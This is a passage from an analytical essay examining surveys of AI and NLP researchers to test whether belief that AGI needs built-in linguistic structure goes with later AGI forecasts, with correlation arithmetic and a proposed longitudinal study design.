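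This result is the most direct published test of the hypothesis, and it counts against a strong link. With 170 responses, a single test would have had about a 96% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.28 in either direction, but only about a 55% chance of detecting one of 0.16. It could therefore easily have missed a link of the size that the Metasurvey suggests.

The question about methods was also imprecise. Respondents could select any number of approaches, so someone could consistently choose both logic-based systems and large datasets. Cognitive science was selected by 48%, integrated cognitive architectures by 42%, neural networks by 40%, faster hardware by 37%, large datasets by 36% and logic-based systems by 21%. Selecting an approach meant only that it might contribute a lot, whereas the hypothesis concerns people who think built-in structure is necessary.

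Some of the answers look careless. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven said that AI of this kind would never have a 50% chance of existing. So more than 20 people seem to have given a date for AI that they also said no method would help produce. Noise like this weakens any correlation.

Müller and Bostrom do not give the correlations or state which kind they calculated. The kind matters because respondents could pick any year up to 5000, and a few very late dates could dominate an ordinary correlation but not a rank correlation. For a 50% chance, the median year was 2040, but the mean was 2081 and the standard deviation was 153 years. Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. If they also left these answers out of the correlations, they excluded some of the strongest doubters.

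Other doubters refused to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing experts expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the matter.

Their sample also combined different groups, and anyone who belonged to two of them was counted twice. The largest group, with 72 of the 170 responses, came from two AGI conferences in Oxford. The groups chose similar methods, except that 46% of the AGI group and none of the most-cited AI authors selected whole-brain emulation. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 in the AGI group and 2050 among the most-cited authors. Because the two groups differed in many other ways, the AGI group's earlier date may not be due to its views on brain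 emulation.

Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so others could calculate the correlation, which is not possible with the Metasurvey. A sensible analysis would rank the dates people gave, with "never" last, and compare those who ticked logic-based systems with those who ticked only faster hardware or large datasets. The result would still describe opinions from 2012 and 2013.

The AI Impacts surveys have much larger samples and cover both machine-learning researchers' AGI timelines and their views on which inputs drive progress. In principle, an analyst could use the individual answers to check whether people who credit progress to computing power expect AGI sooner than people who credit better algorithms. This would test a related idea, but not quite the hypothesis, because a better algorithm can be more general and contain less expert knowledge, as Sutton would prefer.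 Researchers may also think AGI will need something different from what drove past progress.

These surveys also miss some of the people who reject their approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its third survey, in 2023, and that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined after reading the questions because he objected to how they framed the risks. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 2,778 people responded, or about 14% of those invited. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to asking for forecasts at all, because they think the format treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides their uncertainty.

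### Whether current methods are enough

Dietterich later sat on the panel of 24 researchers for AAAI's (2025) report on the future of AI research. AAAI surveyed its community about methods and AGI for the report, but the best-known results don't cover when AGI might arrive. Of the 475 respondents, about 67% worked in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and 53% were in North America.

The AAAI survey's most quoted result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A less familiar result is that 61.8% of those who answered the relevant question thought AI would need at least 50% symbolic techniques to reach human-level reasoning. Together, these results seem to show that most AI researchers doubt scaling because they think AGI needs symbolic structure.

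But the totals alone can't show this. Even if everyone answered both questions, anywhere from 38% to 62% of people could hold both opinions, by the same overlap rule that applied to the Metasurvey. The following table shows what this range would mean for 100 such people, 62 of whom want at least half of the techniques to be symbolic.

| Case | Doubt scaling, among the 62 who want symbolic techniques | Doubt scaling, among the other 38 | Correlation |
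|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest overlap | 38 (61%) | 38 (100%) | −0.44 |
| No relationship | 47 (76%) | 29 (76%) | 0 |
| Largest overlap | 62 (100%) | 14 (37%) | +0.72 |

In every row, 76 people doubt scaling. In the first row, the people who want symbolic techniques are less doubtful than everyone else, who all think scaling will fail for some other reason. This isn't very plausible, but only an analysis of the individual answers could rule it out.

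The real range is probably even wider because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only slightly more than 55%, or about 261 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and about 161 of these wanted at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. If all 475 respondents answered the question on scaling, 114 did not doubt scaling, and all 114 could be among the 161. Then as few as 47 people may have held both opinions, or 18% of those who answered the questions on reasoning.

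The question about symbolic techniques is also strange, because it is not obvious what it would mean for a system to be 50% symbolic. A respondent might think of the share of code, of computing time or of problems that need logic. About 37% chose at least 50% but less than 75%, which may have been a convenient middle answer for people who didn't know. Only 24.8% said 75% or more, and 38.2% said 25% or less. It is correct to say that more than 60% want at least half, but this makes opinion sound firmer than it probably was.

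People can doubt scaling for reasons unrelated to symbols. Among the 31% of respondents who answered AAAI's questions on robots and other embodied AI, three-quarters agreed that having a body is important for the future of AI research. Some doubters may think AGI needs to learn by acting in the physical world, which is an objection to text-trained models but not an argument for using grammar or logic. Others may want a new general learning method.

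The phrase "current AI approaches" is also broad, covering everything the field already does. This includes symbolic programs that check computer chips or plan schedules, as AAAI stresses in its report. Summaries, however, often turn the 76% into a statement about large language models. Someone could believe that AGI will come from joining today's symbolic programs to today's neural networks, and it isn't clear whether this person should call the scaling of current approaches likely or unlikely to succeed.

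Even a strong correlation between the two answers would only connect two opinions about methods. It would reveal nothing about dates.

Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers in AI, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). When asked whether current systems based on large language models are intelligent, 29% agreed. About 40% agreed when asked about future systems "based on a similar technology". The second question is closer to a forecast, but it has no time limit, and a system can be intelligent without being AGI.

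Opinions about whether current systems are intelligent differed by field. About 86% of computational linguists and 73% of those who gave their field as AI did not consider them intelligent. About 45% of cognitive scientists did, as did 60% of researchers in human–computer interaction, though that field had only eight respondents. Cognitive scientists were among the most favourable, which suggests that researchers don't divide simply into students of human cognition who doubt systems without built-in structure and engineers who don't.

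The differences between fields were not statistically significant for future systems, though some groups were small, so the fields may still disagree. The result suggests that a person's opinion of today's systems is not a reliable substitute for a forecast. Some respondents who thought current systems unintelligent expected later ones to succeed.

Højer and colleagues also asked what current systems lack. About 59% of respondents said reasoning and 54% said generalisation, the ability to handle new types of data and situations. People who believe in built-in structure often make these two complaints, but so do people who expect more training to fix them. Højer and colleagues published the individual answers with some background details removed, so one could check whether the people who see these gaps also doubt future systems. That check would not show whether they believe experts must supply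 the missing part.

### Wanting AGI later and expecting it later

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and correlated their opinions on AI safety with what he calls desired AGI timelines. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) He asked when people *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", not when respondents expected it to be built. The survey is therefore less relevant here than the word "timelines" may suggest.

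Field found that people who wanted AGI soon were more likely to believe that humans could simply switch off a misbehaving AI. Their average agreement was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. It makes sense that people who think AI is controllable would want it sooner, but these results don't measure when either group expects AGI.

Researchers' preferences about when AGI arrives can even be the opposite of their forecasts. The AI safety researchers in Field's sample mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". They also disagreed more strongly than any other group that AGI is too far away to worry about, with an average of 1.86, compared with 3.18 among academics. They apparently wanted AGI late because they thought it might come early. An analyst who mistook their preferences for forecasts would wrongly conclude that they expected AGI late.

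Two of Field's other statements are much more relevant to the hypothesis: 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. If people who doubt current methods expect AGI later, responses to these two statements should be negatively correlated.

| Group | Existing paradigms can produce AGI (average) | AGI is too far away to worry about (average) |
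|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 3.57 | 1.86 |
| Academics | 2.40 | 3.18 |
| Industry | 2.29 | 2.93 |

The safety researchers fit this pattern, since they had the most confidence in existing methods and were least inclined to think AGI was far away. Academics and people in industry don't fit it, since people in industry had slightly less confidence in existing methods than academics did but were also slightly less inclined to think AGI was far away.

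If the two answers were unrelated within each group, the differences between the three groups would produce an overall correlation of only about −0.09, almost entirely because of the safety researchers. There were very few of them, probably seven, since all nine of their published averages are multiples of one-seventh. Field recruited most of them from the fellowship programme that supported his study, and they may have picked up both opinions there.

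The patterns within the groups matter more. Field describes the "too far away" statement as "highly correlated with other beliefs", but those beliefs include several about risk as well as the one about existing methods. The statement also combines a date with a judgement about what deserves worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2070 but thinks the world should prepare now would both disagree with it.

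Neither statement mentions built-in structure. One of Field's respondents wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" This person might want symbolic rules, robots or a better learning algorithm. The survey also defined AGI as systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a demanding standard. A person might doubt that existing methods could meet it but think they are enough for AI that matches ordinary people.

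In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers, of whom 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible and less likely to name hype as their main worry (2%, compared with 10% of those who did not).

These comparisons come from a much bigger sample than Field's but have the same limits for this purpose. O'Donovan and colleagues did not compare answers about AGI with opinions about methods, and "inevitable" has no date. Someone certain that AGI will arrive in 2150 should agree with the statement, while someone who gives it a 70% chance by 2035 might not.

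In one survey, 51% of researchers call AGI inevitable, and in another, 76% doubt that scaling will produce it. Many researchers probably expect AGI from something other than scaling, but the two surveys don't establish this. The percentages come from different samples, so the overlap rule doesn't apply, and neither survey gives the share who hold both opinions.

### Whether the 2022 answers still hold

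The Metasurvey closed before ChatGPT appeared, and AI has changed enormously since. The latest answers in the newer surveys date from around the beginning of 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues collected the answers they published in 2026 two years earlier, in 2024. It is therefore unclear how well these surveys reflect what researchers think at the end of 2026.

Højer and colleagues see signs that average opinion has changed. In the Metasurvey, respondents split almost evenly on the understanding item, while in the newer survey only about 36% said that current systems lack understanding. The comparison is shaky because the Metasurvey asked what a text-only model could do in principle, whereas Højer and colleagues asked people to tick what was missing from existing systems, many of which learn from more than text.

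People also seem to have left boxes empty for other reasons. About 47% did not tick embodiment as something that systems such as ChatGPT lack, even though a chatbot has no body, so the 36% for understanding is probably too low as well. Opinion may have changed since 2022, but this comparison can't show by how much.

Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine gave more vivid accounts of changing their minds. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gave GPT-3 logic questions to prove that it had only memorised its answers, but ended up telling his group that it was "much more than a party trick". Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist, tried GPT-3 on his former students' dissertation topics and felt he could reproduce five years of work in a month. Both events came soon after GPT-3's release in 2020, so the Metasurvey could already have captured such changes.

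Liam Dugan recalled that in 2022 he dismissed the people who believed scaling would lead to general intelligence. "And then ChatGPT comes out," he said. Iz Beltagy said that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. But Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of language models, still considers the move towards chatbots a dead end, and Anna Rogers does not think that anyone has solved language.

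The 19 interviewees were chosen for a story about upheaval and were recalling their earlier opinions with hindsight. The interviews make it very plausible that average opinion shifted, but they contain no predicted dates for AGI, so they can't show whether the correlation between views on inductive bias and expectations about AGI changed.

An average and a correlation can change independently. Suppose that Asha, Bruno, Carla, Deng and Elif, the five imaginary respondents from the first example, each saw an impressive new model and moved their AGI dates five years earlier. The average would also move five years earlier, but the order and the correlation of −0.6 would stay the same. If Asha alone changed her date, from 2060 to 2030, she would move from fourth place to first. The sum of the squared differences would fall from 32 to 14, and the correlation would change from −0.6 to +0.3.

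The next table applies the same idea to the Metasurvey. Its first row uses the earlier guess of −0.16 for the missing correlation between the structure and progress items. The other rows show three hypothetical ways agreement with the progress item could have risen to 80% while belief in structure stayed at 50%.

| Scenario | Believers in structure who see progress | Others who see progress | All | Correlation |
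|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (guess) | 49% | 65% | 57% | −0.16 |
| Both groups become more positive | 74% | 86% | 80% | −0.15 |
| Believers in structure catch up | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Mainly the others change | 65% | 95% | 80% | −0.38 |

A new survey that found 80% agreement would fit any of the last three rows. It would show that the 57% figure was out of date, but not whether the link still held.

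The interviews offer some support for the row in which believers in structure catch up. Ray Mooney, who runs an AI laboratory at the University of Texas, still thinks that the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, is "not conceptually the right model" for processing language. But he hadn't realised that training it on a lot of data could "do amazing things". He seems to have changed his mind about what the technology can do but not about how language works. If many researchers did the same, belief in built-in structure could remain common while its link to doubts about AGI faded.

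Loyalty to a camp could have strengthened or weakened the correlation. Several of those interviewed remember 2020 to 2022 as a time when people had to be for or against language models. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate, saw people she looked up to on different sides and didn't know which to join. If that pressure has eased, researchers may now feel freer to combine opinions that once belonged to rival camps, which would weaken the correlation. The correlation may have become stronger, though, if the success of ChatGPT drove the remaining critics closer together.

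The terms in the questions have also changed meaning. In 2022, the Metasurvey asked whether scaling up "existing techniques" would be enough for NLP. AAAI's report describes language models that search for documents before answering and use outside tools such as calculators. It also lists newer "large reasoning models" among attempts to make AI reasoning more reliable. A respondent today could count all of these as existing techniques, though someone in 2022 would have called some of them missing.

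Jonas, an imaginary researcher, believes that a language model must use a separate symbolic program for arithmetic and logic. In 2022, he rejected the scaling item because he did not consider this combination an existing technique, and he accepted the expert-bias item because it mentions symbolic systems. Now that language models routinely use such programs, he could accept both items without changing his view of what machines need.

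If many researchers are like Jonas, agreement with the scaling item would rise and its negative correlation with the expert-bias item would weaken, even if no one changed their mind. Repeating the 2022 wording would not give a reliable comparison. A new survey would have to name the techniques it covers and include separate questions about those that have appeared since 2022.

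## Competing explanations and how to tell them apart

Suppose that researchers who believe in built-in structure really are somewhat less likely to see progress towards AGI. There are at least four possible reasons:

- Belief in built-in structure makes people doubt AGI. A researcher decides that machines need grammar, notices that nobody has built any into current systems, and concludes that AGI is far off.
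- Doubt about AGI makes people favour other methods. She concludes that today's systems aren't leading to AGI, wonders what they lack, and settles on structure.
- Both opinions follow from a judgement of what language models can do. If the models don't impress her, she will probably think that they need something extra and that they are not a big step towards AGI.
- Both opinions follow from training, employer or group identity. A linguistics department and a company that sells large models may each pass on a whole set of views.

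Several of these could be true at once, even of the same person, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Link among people with the same opinion of language models | Link among people with the same background | Which opinion changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in structure causes doubt about AGI | Remains, unless the belief works through that opinion | Remains | Structure |
| Doubt about AGI causes belief in structure | Remains, unless the doubt works through that opinion | Remains | AGI |
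| Opinion of language models shapes both | Disappears | Remains | Language models |
| Background shapes both | Remains, unless background works through that opinion | Disappears | No fixed order |

The idea that doubt about AGI drives views on methods seems the least likely of the four explanations, at least for most NLP researchers. Only 16.2% of respondents to Højer and colleagues' survey saw developing intelligent systems as one of their research goals. A researcher who wants a better translation system has little reason to choose methods based on whether they would produce AGI.

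People who give up on large models can also turn to many approaches besides built-in structure. Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, and the most popular answer (33%) was better problem formulation and task design. If doubt about AGI made people look for other approaches in general, the progress item should have a clear negative correlation with the wish for more insights from other fields. That correlation is not among the 20 largest, so it can be no stronger than about −0.28. This is only mild evidence against that explanation, because a correlation of −0.2 would still fit it.

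### Holding opinions of language models fixed

A partial correlation measures how closely two answers go together among people who gave similar answers to a third question. To calculate it, an analyst uses the third answer to predict each of the other two, then correlates the prediction errors. If a is the correlation between structure and understanding, b the correlation between progress and understanding, and c the correlation between structure and progress, the partial correlation is

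(c − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The published values are a = −0.38 and b = +0.42, so ab is about −0.16 and the square root is about 0.84. If c is −0.28, the most negative value that the list of 20 allows, the partial correlation is (−0.28 + 0.16) ÷ 0.84, or about −0.14. If c is −0.16, the partial correlation is zero.

Answers to the understanding item are noisy, so controlling for them doesn't fully control for people's real opinions. The last column of the next table shows a and b corrected for this noise, again assuming a reliability of 0.6.

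| Structure–progress correlation | With the understanding item fixed | With noise in that item removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.28 | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| −0.16 | 0.00 | +0.14 |
| −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.23 |

So even the strongest link the list allows could come almost entirely from people's opinions of language models. If the link is weaker, the partial correlation may be positive, which would mean that among people equally impressed by language models, those who believe in structure are slightly more likely to see progress towards AGI, perhaps because they think they know what to add.

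These figures fit the explanation that researchers' judgement of language models shapes their views on both grammar and AGI, but they don't establish it. The figures would be the same if that judgement were an intermediate step between the two views. In that case, researchers might learn as students that language needs explicit grammar, infer that a model trained only on text can't understand language, and conclude that such models are not a step towards AGI. If the judgement shapes both views, researchers might instead try out a language model, form an opinion of it, and adjust their views on grammar and AGI to match.

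In both populations, the correlation between structure and progress is −0.16, and it disappears after controlling for the understanding item. But belief in structure causes all of the doubt about AGI in the first population and none of it in the second. The three correlations would also be the same if the chain ran backwards, from doubt about AGI to doubt about understanding to belief in structure. These possibilities therefore cannot be distinguished using the three correlations alone, however large the sample.

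The populations would respond differently to something that changed only people's views on grammar. Suppose a new theory of language convinced many researchers that explicit grammar is unnecessary, but included nothing new about what current models can do. Those researchers would become more optimistic about AGI in the first population but not in the second.

A partial correlation can also mislead if opinions on structure and progress both influence the answer on understanding. Even if the two opinions were unrelated, controlling for that answer would create a correlation of about +0.19 between them. This is because a researcher who believes in grammar but still thinks a text-only model could understand language probably has another reason for optimism, such as being impressed by recent progress.

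The understanding item is an imperfect measure of this judgement because a researcher could agree with it and still think poorly of every model available in 2022.

### Training, employer and identity

Michael and colleagues correlated respondents' background characteristics with their answers and listed the ten largest correlations. The strongest is −0.25, between working in industry and thinking that private firms have too much influence. The weakest on the list are 0.19, including the one between being a woman and agreeing with the structure item.

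The progress item does not appear in the list, so its correlation with any characteristic in the analysis is at most about 0.19. A characteristic that influences both opinions contributes roughly the product of its two correlations to the correlation between them. For gender, that is at most 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.04. The same limit applies to each of the other characteristics the team analysed, since none correlates above 0.19 with the structure item.

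Even in this extreme case, holding gender fixed would only weaken a structure–progress correlation of −0.28 to about −0.25, or one of −0.16 to about −0.13. The change is small because men and women were each divided on the structure item, even though women were 23 points more likely to agree with it.

Location is another possible explanation for the correlation between the understanding and progress items, but it can't be the main one. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed with the understanding item, compared with 31% in Europe, and living in the United States has a correlation of +0.22 with that item. Controlling for living in the United States would reduce the +0.42 correlation between understanding and progress to no lower than about +0.39.

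Several characteristics together could produce a larger correlation than one alone, but reaching −0.16 would take more than four unrelated characteristics, each at the limit and all working in the same direction. That seems unlikely for the characteristics in the survey.

The limit does not cover characteristics that the survey missed or measured crudely. Michael and colleagues recorded job sector, seniority and subfield, but apparently not the subject of people's degrees or the name of their employer. The "academia" sector includes both linguists who write grammars and engineers who train neural networks. The survey also did not record loyalty to a camp, which may matter more than any of the characteristics it did record.

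Other sources suggest that researchers' training does not determine their views. Højer and colleagues gave researchers a list of ten possible criteria for intelligence and found no significant differences in their choices across research areas or occupations. Generalisation, adaptability and reasoning were the most popular, each chosen by more than 80%. The lack of significant differences counts against the idea that linguists and engineers disagree about AI mainly because their fields taught them different concepts of intelligence. It is weaker evidence about AGI forecasts, because two people can both choose reasoning as a criterion and still disagree about whether a machine will ever reason.

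Højer and colleagues also found that people whose goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to call current systems intelligent. Having that goal in common might therefore lead people to a similar outlook. But people who are already impressed by AI are also more likely to choose that goal, so the direction of causation is again unclear.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AGI timelines. They give no figures, but if they are right, training and employer leave much of the disagreement unexplained.

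### Valuing linguistics without building it in

The survey can support the claim that belief in built-in structure causes doubt about AGI only if the structure item measures that belief. Some respondents may have agreed with the item simply because they think linguistics matters.

Opitz, Wein and Schneider (2025), in *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics*, show how far apart the two beliefs can be. They grant that large language models write fluently and, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, have no direct inductive biases about grammar or how word meanings combine. They found none in the published training procedure for Meta's Llama 3.1. They also accept that high accuracy on an NLP task doesn't always require explicit linguistic knowledge.

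Their case for linguistics is mostly about the work around the models, where linguists help choose and label data, design fair tests, and describe what goes on inside a network. In one study they cite, rankings of translation systems were correct only when professional translators, rather than casual online workers, did the judging. A researcher can accept all this and still expect AGI from a system with no built-in grammar.

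Opitz and colleagues see a possible role for linguistic biases in languages with little text. They describe an experiment in which language models had to translate an unfamiliar language using a grammar book, and even the largest models did considerably worse than a linguist who had read the same book. Someone could agree with the structure item for this reason, as the imaginary researcher Hiro did, without drawing any conclusion about AGI.

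Futrell and Mahowald hold a similar combination of views. They think that linguistic theory is still relevant despite the success of language models, and that linguists can learn something from these models.

The Metasurvey suggests that many researchers value insights from other fields without believing in built-in structure. Since 82% wanted more of these insights and 50% rejected the structure item, at least 32% did both, ignoring differences in who opted out. The other fields include sociolinguistics and the study of how people use computers, so these respondents weren't all thinking of grammar. If some people accepted the structure item only out of respect for linguistics, the link between actually believing in built-in structure and doubting AGI could be stronger than the item suggests.

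### Three questions between methods and dates

Even a firm belief that AGI needs built-in structure doesn't determine when someone expects AGI to arrive. Sarma and colleagues distinguish whether scaling will keep producing better systems from whether those systems will be sufficient for AGI, which people often treat as the same question.

People can doubt scaling for reasons that have nothing to do with grammar. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Someone who thinks artificial training data can't replace that text may expect progress to slow, even if she sees nothing wrong with the design of current models. Someone else may expect steady improvement for decades, but in systems that never learn to reason about cause and effect. Belief in built-in structure matters mainly for this second kind of doubt.

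Forecast dates for AGI also depend on how fast researchers would find and use any missing ideas. The Metasurvey contains no question about this. The review treats it as part of the disagreement over whether scaling is enough, but this speed deserves a separate question because it can change a forecast by decades.

In their review, Sarma and colleagues divide people who think AGI needs more than scaling into two groups. Those who think specific improvements will be enough expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think the field needs a new paradigm expect it in the 2050s or later. These groups are idealised types, not survey results, and language models wrote most of the review's first draft, which the human authors then checked and revised. Still, the groups illustrate how widely timelines can vary among people who agree that scaling is insufficient.

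Yann LeCun, for example, rejects both scaling and most built-in structure but still allows for human-level AI fairly soon. According to the review, he argues that models that generate text word by word cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. He wants a different learning system, not expert-written grammar. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but added that it could take much longer.

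Three more imaginary researchers illustrate the effect with numbers. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2040 if scaling keeps improving models and those improvements are enough to reach AGI. Otherwise, it will arrive by then only if researchers find the missing ideas and apply them in time.

| Researcher | Scaling keeps delivering | Its results are sufficient, if so | Missing ideas arrive in time, if needed | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
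|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katya | 80% | 25% | 60% | 68% |
| Luis | 80% | 25% | 10% | 28% |
| Mina | 80% | 75% | 10% | 64% |

Katya's chance of AGI through scaling alone is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%. In the other 80% of cases, she gives new ideas a 60% chance of arriving soon enough, which adds 48 points for a total of 68%. Luis has the same opinion of current methods but is much less hopeful about new ideas. Mina trusts scaling far more than Katya does, but their forecasts are nearly the same.

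Opinions about the speed of discovery may also depend on how much people expect AI to contribute. Some people in the review's sceptical group think current systems can't invent the designs that would replace them, so the field must wait for human breakthroughs. Someone who believes structure is missing but expects AI to speed up research could think it will be found within a few years.

### A study that could separate the explanations

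A better survey would define AGI and ask each respondent for the chance that it exists by 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060. The definition can greatly affect the answers. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey should also ask separately about the three questions that connect methods to dates.

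The survey should then ask for the same probabilities on the assumption that nobody builds expert-designed structure into AI. Greta, who expects AGI in 2048 because researchers will need about 25 years to find the right structure, should give a much lower probability of AGI by 2060 on this assumption. Hiro, who wants structure only for languages with few texts, should give the same probability as before. If most believers in structure answered like Hiro, their belief could hardly explain their late dates.

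If respondents are asked to assume only that nobody builds in structure, some will infer that structure turned out to be unnecessary and raise their probabilities. It would be better to ask them to imagine that researchers stop trying to build it in in 2027, for reasons unrelated to whether structure works. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, but to help policymakers see how their decisions might change the outcome.

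A large drop would show that a researcher now treats structure as a requirement for AGI, but not how she came to that view. She may have doubted AGI first and adopted the requirement later.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to interview the same people several times, perhaps every six months for two years. If belief in structure causes doubt about AGI, people who become less convinced of the need for structure should later predict that AGI will arrive sooner. If doubt about AGI comes first, their predictions should change before their opinions on structure. If their judgement of language models drives both, that judgement should change first. Sarma and colleagues describe an existing panel that could include such questions, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

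The order in which opinions change still doesn't prove that one influenced the other, because a new model might separately change people's forecasts within a week and their views on grammar only after a year. The survey should therefore measure people's opinions of current models in every round, using more than one question. If each question has a reliability of 0.6 and all of them measure the same opinion, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.82. The survey should also record people's degree subjects, employers and any camp they identify with.

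A survey could account for respondents' tendency to agree with statements by showing a random half of them a negated version of the statement that AGI will need expert-designed structure. An analyst could then reverse that half's answers and check whether the link with predicted AGI dates is the same in both halves. Michael and colleagues decided against negated versions partly because they add complexity, but that matters less in a survey about one link.

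The necessary sample size depends on how weak a link the study should be able to detect. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of respondents is roughly

(2.8 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

Here r is the absolute value of the true correlation, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. A correlation of 0.16 gives a z of about 0.161 and a required sample of about 300.

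| True correlation | Respondents needed |
|---|---|
| 0.28 | 100 |
| 0.16 | 300 |
| 0.14 | 400 |
| 0.10 | 780 |

The strongest partial correlation that could remain after controlling for the understanding item is −0.14, and detecting it would take more people than the Metasurvey had. A study that needed 300 participants at the last interview would have to start with about 430 if 30% dropped out before then.

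Comparing groups requires a much larger sample. To tell whether the correlation is −0.16 among linguists but zero among engineers, a study would need about 600 people in each group. The total of 1,200 is nearly four times the number of people the Metasurvey analysed, and all of them would have to include dates in their answers.
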